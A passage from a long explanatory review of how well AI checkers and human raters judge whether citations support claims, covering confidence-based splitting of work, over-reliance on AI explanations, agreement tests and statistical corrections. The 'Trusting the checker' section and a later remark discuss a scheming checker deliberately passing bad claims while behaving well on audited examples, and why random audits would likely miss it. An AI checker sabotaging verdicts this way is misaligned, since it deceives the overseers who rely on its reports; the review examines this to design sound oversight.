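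Telling the models what to look for helped only in part. A checklist of the exact statistical tests cut the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems a little too strong, since the influence fell further when the statistics were impossible, as it should. With Qwen 32B, the same checklist raised the analyst's influence in both cases.

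These models were doing the writer's job of combining sources, in one fixed kind of thread, and none was checking citations. But the study suggests how a bad number could get through. The writer might rely on a source because it looks rigorous and cite it accurately, and the checker would then confirm that the source contains the number without anyone having asked whether the number is possible.

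A human rater following the usual instructions would pass the claim too, because those instructions cover only whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Raters would also need instructions to judge the source itself, and few people hired online know how small a p-value a given experiment can produce. Pradhan and Goley didn't test any people, so the human advantage here is an assumption.

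A developer could instead ask a model to review each source separately. Models did well on some of the faults in such reviews, but all six also criticised every valid source, so this approach would need work. The study gives a good reason to have specialists examine the sources behind important claims, but much less reason to pay raters to repeat a support check.

### Who decides what counts as support

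Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about what people want, because a model can only predict the answers that people supply. They add that human values change over time, and that a model is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation unless someone asks them.

This applies to citations because support depends on what the reader can be expected to know, as with the *Lord of the Rings* running times. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello met a similar problem in their video audit, where GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied their "overstated" category more strictly than the annotator did. Rereading the transcripts wouldn't settle who was right, because that depends on how much exaggeration the audit's users will tolerate.

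A checker's strictness can change the results a lot. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on the same AI answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. In pairwise comparisons of three of the checkers, when one flagged a citation, the other also flagged it less than a third of the time.

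On 208 human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o rejected more than half of the supported claims and accepted 8% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore, a checker with only 3 billion parameters, rejected 10% of the supported claims and accepted 46% of the unsupported ones. Someone has to decide which checker's errors are more acceptable for a given use, and the checkers' own verdicts are not a basis for that decision.

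A developer also can't confirm a checker's standard by asking more models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three human annotators graded models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step of the reasoning was present. The model judges were also consistent, but they shared a pattern of grading that differed from the annotators'. This was a small study of legal reasoning, not of citations.

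However, people can set a standard without applying it to every claim. They can write the definition, rule on a few hundred borderline examples and leave the rest to a checker. Support also depends less on values than most of what Jain and colleagues have in mind. For example, whether a page gives 1968 as the year of an album's release doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The argument for human raters is strong for borderline claims and for new kinds of claim that the written definition doesn't cover, but weak for the many ordinary ones.

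### Trusting the checker

Jain and colleagues' argument from trust is that more capable models might learn to scheme, pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate, and might sabotage the rating process. They cite 2024 work in which Meinke and colleagues found frontier models capable of scheming. People scheme too, but institutions have long experience of giving people authority and guarding against its abuse.

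Auditing a random sample of verdicts is a good way to estimate how often a checker errs, but a poor way to find a few deliberate errors. Suppose a checker judges 10,000 claims and knowingly passes 20 bad ones. An audit of 300 randomly chosen verdicts has about a 54% chance of including none of the 20. If it does include one, the auditor sees a single wrong verdict in 300 and will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

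Even careless human raters would do better here if they read all 10,000 claims. If they noticed only half of the unsupported claims, they would still catch about 10 of the 20. They would also raise many false alarms, and the cost would be enormous. But of the four arguments, only this one favours having people read everything, at least where a single bad claim could do serious harm.

The argument that a model might sabotage its checks has the least evidence behind it. Jain and colleagues offer no case of a model sabotaging a fact-check or a citation check. A developer who worries about this could choose a checker that is too simple to scheme. Goo and colleagues found that AttrScore told supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o did on their 208 pairs. A randomly chosen supported claim had a 0.88 chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one with AttrScore,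 and a 0.87 chance with GPT-4o. However, 208 pairs is a small sample, and small checkers may not keep up as writers improve.

### Human standards without human reading

Supporters of replacement can accept most of this and still object that it doesn't show a person must read every claim. People can define support, label a test set, measure the checker against it, choose how strict it should be, and then let it check claims on its own. Jain and colleagues partly concede this, saying that even if developers switched entirely to AI raters for training, they might still use people to train and evaluate those raters, or to write the rules that the AI follows.

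Goo and colleagues show how a limited number of human labels can control an imperfect checker's miss rate. Their checker scores each citation by how likely it is to be supported. The team takes the scores of n citations that people have labelled unsupported. For a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The system flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

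Suppose people have labelled 99 unsupported citations and the developer wants to miss no more than 10% of new ones. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among their scores. The system flags it in 90 of those positions, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

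The method works even with a poor checker, because the threshold is then set so that it flags many good citations as well. Goo and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if new unsupported citations are harder to spot than the labelled ones. The writing model's mistakes may change during training, so people would have to label new examples from time to time. The method also wouldn't stop a scheming checker, which could behave well on the labelled examples and badly elsewhere.

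The human labels also have to be reliable enough to test a checker against, and Jain and colleagues expect experts to find such labels harder to produce as AI improves. A developer who follows this plan would pay for far fewer hours of human reading than TREC did, but would need better readers.

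## The case for splitting the work by confidence

Supporters of a split agree with one camp that models get most ordinary claims right, and with the other that people are sometimes better on difficult ones. If the checker decides only the claims where its confidence is high, people can spend their reading hours on the claims where they are most likely to change the verdict.

According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, this arrangement is the dominant way of combining people with language models in annotation work. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) gives a small example from clinical trials. A model settled the reference labels, and two experts reviewed the 40 items on which its confidence was lowest. They confirmed 35 of these and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. The team concluded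 that the labels were about as accurate as those of two people working independently. The check is too small to show that, because getting 24 out of 24 right is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

Splitting the work improves on the model's accuracy only if people do better than the model on the items they receive. If e is the share of items that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and the model on those items, the gain over the model alone is e × (h − a). People who are less accurate than the model overall can still improve the result, as long as low confidence marks the items where the model is weak and people do better.

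### The DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study is the best-known test of this idea in AI oversight. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the reference label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. It divided a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and rated the sentence. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out the runs that broke the required format, which left 33 on average. The majority rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate and 13 rated it inaccurate, the verdict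 was "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and it always lay between 0.5 and 1 because the AI only used two ratings.

The 475 online raters did their own searches. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the team took the majority rating. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human majority was right on 80.6% according to the paper's main text and 84.7% according to an appendix, both lower than the AI's accuracy.

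The team then tried several confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.62, the AI kept 1,638 sentences (85% coverage) and 280 went to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain matches the formula, which gives 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points.

The table shows where the errors were. The counts come from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two. The last column shows results for raters who had help from the AI, in an experiment described below.

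| | AI alone | Split, raters without help | Split, raters with quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 1,638 sentences the AI keeps | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Errors in the 280 escalated sentences | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| All errors | 236 | 205 | 168 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, but it kept so many that they still included 125 errors, about three fifths of all the errors left after the split. No person checked those sentences, so even if raters had got all 280 escalated sentences right, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

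Raising the threshold would show people more of the 125, but it would also let them overrule the AI on sentences it judges better than they do. Above a threshold of about 0.74, splitting the work did no better than using the AI alone.

Rating only the 280 escalated sentences, instead of every sentence, cut human labour from about 420 hours to about 61, assuming 5.5 ratings per sentence at the raters' average pace. The human ratings removed 31 errors, at about two hours of reading each. That may be a poor use of raters' time for a score that averages over many claims. It makes more sense where a wrong verdict does real harm, or where the corrected labels will be used many times.

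### Showing raters what the AI found

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help the people who receive the hard sentences, even though it does worse than they do on those sentences. The experiment had ten conditions, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. Each condition had about 72 raters, and no one took part in more than one.

One group saw only the AI's search queries and results. Another also saw the quotes the AI had selected. Six more saw different combinations of the AI's evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last, a "debate" group, saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every group with help also saw warnings that the material could mislead.

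On the 280 escalated sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Of the nine kinds of help tested, only search results with quotes significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This is weak evidence, because if all nine were useless and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low.

Separating the sentences that the AI got right from those it got wrong gives a clearer picture.

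| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The "about 45%" follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call the second effect over-reliance, defined as doing worse with help than without it on the items the AI gets wrong. They found it in the groups that saw the AI's judgment together with its reasoning or its confidence. Raters who saw the judgment alone also did worse on these items, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054 or higher), so showing only the judgment is not clearly safe.

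Over-reliance on the AI does more harm after the work is split, because the sentences escalated to people are those where human judgment is useful and the AI is less reliable. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict was right about seven times in eight, so a rater who followed it would usually do well. On the escalated sentences it was right only three times in five, so a persuasive argument for its verdict often supported a wrong answer.

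Quotes seem to have worked because they gave raters something to read without telling them what to conclude. The quotes may also have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone and the debate both made little difference. Raters in the debate group had twice as much text as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many stopped reading it.

### How far other studies agree

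Other studies have found similar effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence made them 12% more likely to switch answers when they should have. The AI's stated confidence predicted their decisions only weakly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. They also relied on the AI too little, even though the researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time.

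A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores on how well people and AI work together, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. That result is an average over many tasks, and explanations or scores that help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong can easily show no effect on average.

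The most recent evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), in which Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items were about AI behaviour, such as whether an assistant was being deceptive. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to the model.

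Groups of three raters did worse with help on the items that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone. They were right 20.6% of the time with help and 36.7% without it. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom picked the right one, doing so in 11% of such cases on a test about deception.

In another condition, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers, and their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This loss didn't show up in overall accuracy, which hardly changed in either condition because raters improved on the items the models got right.

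Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so they can't show that assistance caused all of this. But the pattern matches the DeepMind experiment, where separate groups worked on the same sentences.

Paying for accuracy didn't remove over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those sentences. With a bonus, the advantage of search results and quotes over no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

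### Practice overtakes the help

The 91.3% figure comes from a further experiment, in which the team showed search results and quotes to 264 raters and took the majority verdict on each sentence. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 escalated sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% from raters without help.

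But the two groups also differed in experience. Jain and colleagues had opened the new experiment to people who had taken part before, and they accept that these raters' extra practice may have raised the result.

A third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. The team brought back the same pool of raters to rate all 1,918 sentences. On the escalated sentences, individual raters were now right 74.1% of the time without help, close to the 75.1% that earlier raters reached with quotes. Splitting the work with these practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with search results and quotes, a negligible difference.

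Giving practised raters all the available help, including the AI's judgment and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Splitting the work then gave an accuracy of 88.9%, which was higher than the AI's alone but lower than when the same raters worked unaided. Varying the help by level of confidence was no better than giving a single kind of help.

The gains from splitting the work lasted better than the gains from assisting raters. Splitting beat the AI alone in every wave, and its gain with unassisted raters grew from 1.6 points to 2.6 as they improved. Every kind of assistance also increased the time raters spent on each sentence. A developer with a stable group of raters would probably do better to spend money on training them than on building an assistant.

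### A threshold chosen after the fact

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, and they call this a key limitation. Part of the gain could be luck. Some of it is probably real, since a range of thresholds beat the AI alone and new ratings in the third wave also produced a gain. But the third wave reused the AI's verdicts and the reference labels, so any luck in those carried over.

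Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on one group of items and tested them on another. Their 260 set-ups varied the dataset, the confidence measure and its rescaling, and the pairing of model and raters. In each set-up, they tried several rules for choosing between the model's answer and the raters' answer. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, splitting the work scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the model alone, whichever did better. However, when all 3,163 test items were pooled, a simple rule that kept the answer with the higher confidence gained 0.9 points over each model. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the people or the model had it would have gained 12 or 13 points.

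People and models make different mistakes, but confidence is a poor guide to which of them to trust. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. That is better than chance, but Sonnet is still as confident in many of its wrong answers as in its right ones.

An earlier follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, was only a little more encouraging. It used 1,886 items on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. Combining the majority answer from 20 GPT-5-mini responses with human ratings, according to confidence, gained 0.4 points over the model alone.

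Rishub Jain, joint first author of the DeepMind study, led both follow-ups. He and others have since left DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million to build judges that combine people and AI (*Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*). Their strong interest in the idea working makes these modest results more believable.

Most of the items in the later studies have little to do with checking evidence. The closest are 240 test questions from the FACTS benchmark, which the models answered using web search. Shi and colleagues don't know whether the raters searched too. Sonnet answered 81.2% of the questions correctly and groups of raters answered 80.4% correctly, while combining them by confidence gave about 86%. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.2% correctly, and no version of the split improved on that significantly. Choosing perfectly between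 the raters' answers and the model's would have added only about 4 points for Gemini, compared with 10 for Sonnet.

This matters for the DeepMind result because its AI rater was based on a 2024 model. When a model becomes much more capable than the available raters, they would correct fewer of its mistakes, so splitting the work helps less. A developer would have to repeat the measurement with every new checker.

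Supporters could reply that people still offer something a second model doesn't. When Shi and colleagues paired Sonnet with Gemini, a perfect choice between the two would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% when either model was paired with people. This is a good argument for keeping people in the system, but it doesn't show how to use them.

### One rater or five

The 71.3% human accuracy on the escalated sentences came from a majority vote, but many projects can afford only one reader per claim. Individual raters in the second wave were right on 67.3% of these sentences, and at that rate the split would gain about 1 point over the AI instead of 1.6. The comparison was fair because the AI's verdict was also a majority, taken over dozens of runs, but a developer who uses fewer raters or fewer runs shouldn't expect the published figures.

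The raters weren't experts either. The team recruited them from an online pool filtered for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Better raters would probably strengthen the case for a split, as the practised ones did, but they would cost more per hour, and the 125 errors in the cases the AI kept would remain.

### From the open web to one cited page

The DeepMind raters judged whether a sentence was true, using evidence from anywhere, not whether a particular source supported it. Jain and colleagues let their raters mark a sentence "unsupported" but counted that as "inaccurate" in the analysis, so their results can't show how well people judge support alone.

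*AtomCite* (2026) describes a checker for citations to single pages of long documents. The checker applies a strict version of the rule, in which only the cited page counts as evidence for the verdict. It also looks at up to two pages on either side, but only to suggest a better citation. A rater working under this rule couldn't mark a claim as supported because a different page supports it.

This probably removes one advantage that people had in the DeepMind experiment, where a rater who searched with different words could find a page the AI had missed. With a fixed citation, both read the same text, so people would have to do better by reading more carefully or by judging borderline wording more sensibly. They might well do so, but it isn't safe to assume it, because the TREC assessors overlooked sentences in the middle of short passages.

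The contested citations from Leung and colleagues can't settle this, because the reference label was the verdict of the person who read them, so that person was right by definition.

A citation checker can also signal doubt by answering that the evidence is insufficient, but a developer who escalates every such verdict would send people many claims that the source plainly settles. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) compared ten model judges on the same evidence and found that, for most of them, the larger share of "not enough information" verdicts reflected the judge's tendency to abstain. Larger models weren't consistently better. Judges with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on more of the claims that the evidence could settle than one with 9 billion. Clearer instructions about which inferences the checker may draw could reduce these unnecessary escalations.

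Some doubtful citations may not need human review. When Goo and colleagues' system flags a citation, it ranks the other passages available to the writer and proposes the best one as a replacement, making the change only if the checker accepts the new passage. Since Amani and colleagues found that a different citation or an uncited page often supports a claim, a step like this could leave fewer citations for human raters to check.

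The DeepMind findings also suggest that, for the remaining cases, the checker could mark the passages that seem relevant without showing raters its verdict. This might help raters find the kind of evidence that TREC's assessors missed, but marking the wrong passage could steer them away from the right one.

A developer can find out whether splitting the work by confidence helps with citation checking without reading every citation. If about 15% of citations fall below the threshold, as in the DeepMind experiment, a run of 1,900 leaves roughly 280 to read. That was enough in the experiment to detect an 11-point difference between people and the AI. Getting labels good enough to show who was right is harder, because careful readers often disagree about the citations on which a checker has low confidence.

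## Whose judgement is the standard when raters disagree?

To measure how well a checker agrees with people, a developer has to choose whose judgement to compare it with. The reference label may come from one rater, the majority of several, an expert, or someone who corrected a model's draft. This choice can change the checker's score a good deal, even though its verdicts stay the same.

Suppose three raters each give the right yes-or-no verdict on 80% of claims, and their errors are independent. Their majority verdict is then right on about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A perfect checker would agree with any one rater on 80% of claims and with the majority on about 90%. Any two raters would agree with each other on only 68%.

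The choice of standard can determine whether models look better or worse than people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people score the same answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. For scores of whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation averaged 0.42 between a model and a single person and 0.47 between two people. The models' correlation rose to 0.52 when the team compared their scores with the average of all three people's.

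An expert's label is probably better than a crowd worker's, but one expert's labels don't show how often an equally good expert would disagree. When a person corrects labels drafted by a model, the final labels probably favour checkers similar to that model. At TREC 2024, the assessors matched GPT-4o's labels much more often when they could see those labels.

### High agreement on easy claims

Raw agreement also says little when most claims have support. The following table shows invented verdicts on 100 claims.

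| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Rater rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The checker and the rater agree on 92 claims, but they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16. The checker found only one of the five claims that the rater rejected.

### The alternative annotator test

A developer can't tell from kappa how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with the raters it would replace. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.

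With raters A, B and C, the test starts by setting A aside. For each claim, the developer works out what share of the other two raters agreed with the checker and what share agreed with A. Whichever has the higher share scores a point, and both score if they tie. When verdicts are yes or no, every claim on which B and C disagree is a tie, because any verdict matches exactly one of them. With three raters, the result therefore depends only on claims where the other two agree.

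Let ρ_f be the share of claims on which the checker scored, and ρ_h the share on which A scored. The null hypothesis is ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the checker being cheaper and faster than a person. The developer uses a paired t-test to decide whether to reject this hypothesis, repeats the test with B and C, and corrects for running several tests. The checker passes if it beats at least half the raters, here two of the three.

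Suppose that on 100 claims the checker and A tie on 80, A does better on 12 and the checker does better on 8. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92. The checker doesn't beat A with ε at 0.1, where the p-value is about 0.09, but it does with ε at 0.2, where the p-value is below 0.001.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, because an expert's time costs more. With the same counts, the checker in this example would therefore fail against a crowd worker and pass against an expert. When the team varied ε, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset below 0.05, and nearly every model passed above 0.3. Because the choice of ε can decide whether a model passes, a developer should make it before seeing the results, and should set ε close to zero where a wrong verdict could do serious harm.

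Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, none of them about citations. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Most of the best models passed with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and they typically needed 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1.

### What a pass allows

A checker that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more rater from the same pool, on the same kind of claim. Passing doesn't show that its verdicts are true, because the raters may make the same mistake.

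Skewed labels can also produce a misleading pass. One of the ten datasets, SummEval, contains human ratings of machine-written summaries. One rating is for consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the original article, which is close to a support check. People gave the top consistency score 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral 7B, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score to most summaries, while the larger models gave it only about 30% of the time. Yet Mistral's scores on SummEval as a whole barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues see the pass as evidence that their method picks up a similarity that correlation misses. For support checking, the pass is a warning, because a checker that accepts nearly everything could pass whenever most claims have support. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

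Weak raters also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want developers to publish how well the raters agreed with one another. A team that includes all three of them later revised the test. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that answers at random and found that it began to pass when agreement among the raters fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

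The newer test also works when different people label different items, as often happens in crowd work. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within an allowed margin of the human value, which by default is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, the disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so alpha must not fall below 0.67. Each item still needs three human labels, but Hirsch and colleagues and the clinical study *Verifiable by Construction* had only two people label each item.

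With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised this to 95, but also gave each model several chances to pass on the same items. The strongest evidence for the test comes from a set of images with known correct labels. On those images, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

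A model can also pass against a whole pool of raters while matching some of them poorly. On a conversation-safety dataset, four models passed against the full pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed against every demographic group separately. The other three failed with Latinx raters. Groups of raters probably differ less on support checks than on safety ratings, but lawyers and general readers might well disagree about whether a court judgment supports a claim about the law.

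### Models that agree with one another

Collecting three human labels per claim is expensive, so developers often ask several models instead and trust the verdict when the models agree. But models can agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement alone doesn't establish that the verdict is right.

Mukherjee and colleagues separated the two by measuring agreement between models, between people, and between models and people on the same 1,182 answers. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of judges.

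| What they scored | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether it meets checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% as strong as people's agreement with each other. On the checkable requirements, it was 88% as strong. The gap was wider in a separate test on health advice, where judges picked the better of two answers, with a kappa of 0.45 between models and 0.13 between models and people. Averaging more models didn't help, because the average moved towards the pattern the models shared rather than towards people's scores.

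This is good evidence against treating a vote among models as a human label, but weaker evidence about citation checks. The answers were in eight Indian languages, which may have been harder for the models than English, and the human raters' agreement with each other was low. Checking a date against a cited page is similar to judging the checkable requirements, where the models did fairly well. But the models also disagreed with people about hallucinations, the criterion closest to support, so developers shouldn't assume that automatic support checks will match human judgement.

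### Testing checkers against fresh labels

A similar problem arises when developers test checkers against labels that models first generated, like those in Leung and colleagues' benchmark, because a checker can score well by making the same mistakes as those models.

In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues propose a yearly contest for automatic judges that would avoid some of this. Other TREC tasks collect answers from competing systems in August. Teams then run their judges on those answers and submit the results in October, before NIST releases its assessors' verdicts in early November. No model can have seen the human labels during training, because they don't exist yet. The organisers compare each judge with the assessors on how it ranks the systems, how it labels single answers and which of two answers it prefers. They encourage researchers to use the winning judge the following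 year whenever human assessment isn't possible.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) tested some simple judges on the pilot data, which cover four tasks from 2025 and 163 sets of answers from competing systems. On a task about the trustworthiness of news articles, a formula combining word matching with answer length ranked the systems better than two language models did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.53 against 0.40 and 0.43. On another task, the same formula reached only 0.26, while the models reached about 0.5. A judge that works on one task therefore may not work on another.

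For citation support, the pilot itself relies on labels from a model. In RAGTIME, a report-writing task, a program built on Llama 3.3 70B produced the official scores for whether citations support the text. Farzi and colleagues tested a judge that used the older Llama 3.1 70B and the same program's support-checking prompt. Its ranking of the systems matched the official one with a tau of 0.47. This figure compares two Llama-based judges, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. Farzi and colleagues attribute the gap to the different model versions and a different way of combining the verdicts. A tau of 0.47 is low for such similar judges, which suggests that the support scores are sensitive to small choices in the set-up.

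### Correcting a biased checker

A checker can give a good estimate of how often a system cites well even if the checker doesn't agree closely with people. If a developer knows how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects citations, simple arithmetic can remove the bias from the estimate.

Let p be the true share of claims with support. The checker passes the supported claims that it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts:

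observed pass rate = p × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − p) × false pass rate

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false reject rate)

Suppose the checker passes 60% of a system's claims, and a human-labelled sample shows a false pass rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 20%. The corrected pass rate, p, is then (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%, which is 11 percentage points above the checker's figure.

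The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. If they came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of about 63% to 80%, however many claims the checker reads. The correction also becomes unstable as the two error rates grow. At 40% each, the divisor is 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by five. If the two rates add up to 100%, the checker's verdicts carry no information and the formula fails.

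The error rates also have to match the system being tested. If a new writer had the same true rate of 71% but its unsupported claims were harder to spot, the checker might wrongly pass 30% of them. It would then pass about 66% of all claims, and a developer who still used the old false pass rate of 10% would report that 80% had support.

### How many claims people need to read

A developer can avoid this by taking a new sample of human ratings for each system. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a design and a formula for the sample size. The model rates every item, and people rate a random subsample. The investigator sets each item's chance of selection. In the simplest version, the estimate is the model's average rating plus the average difference (human minus model) on the items that people rated.

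With the checker above, people might read a random 100 of the 2,000 claims. They would accept about 14 that the checker had rejected and reject about 3 that it had accepted, which would raise its estimate by 11 points, from 60% to 71%. This works even if the checker is a poor judge, because the random sample includes its mistakes in their true proportions, but the estimate is then less precise.

Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a model, and let N be the number of items the model rates. R² measures how well the model's ratings predict people's, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews:

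n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

In Kim's example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7. Dividing N by 1 + 9/0.3 = 31 gives about 64.5, so 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings can't reduce this number below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The checker with error rates of 10% and 20% is a weaker predictor, with an R² of about 0.42. With it, a developer would need about 122 human reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without it, a margin of about 6 points either way. This assumes that the developer first converts each verdict into the chance that a person would accept the claim, about 95% after a pass and 36% after a rejection. The saving is much smaller than one might expect from the checker's speed.

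Kim also considers assigning more human reviews to the types of item where the model predicts human judgements less well. This saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the model was very good on one type and poor on the other (R² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the difference was moderate. A plain random sample is probably good enough for most citation audits.

The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, people will read too few claims. The design also treats the human ratings as correct. If one tired rater does all the reading, that rater's mistakes will affect the final figure, so the reviews should go to the best readers available. With 122 claims, a developer could afford three such readers and check how well they agree.

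These corrections improve the average but don't change individual verdicts. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker in the example rejects 400, of which about 143 have support, and accepts 600, of which about 29 don't. The human sample gives a rough count of the wrong verdicts but doesn't identify them. A developer can use the corrected figure to compare two systems or track one over time, but any single accepted claim still has about a 5% chance of lacking support. In training, correcting the average wouldn't stop the writer from being penalised for the 143 supported claims that the checker rejects.

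## Do writer and checker make the same mistakes?

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and a checker gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's, it will pass about 10 of the 100 unsupported claims and reject about 90 of the 900 supported ones. If the checker tends to misread sources in the same way as the writer, it might pass 40 of the unsupported claims and reject 60 of the supported ones. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second it passes four times as many unsupported claims, and the share of accepted claims that lack support rises from 1.2% to 4.5%.

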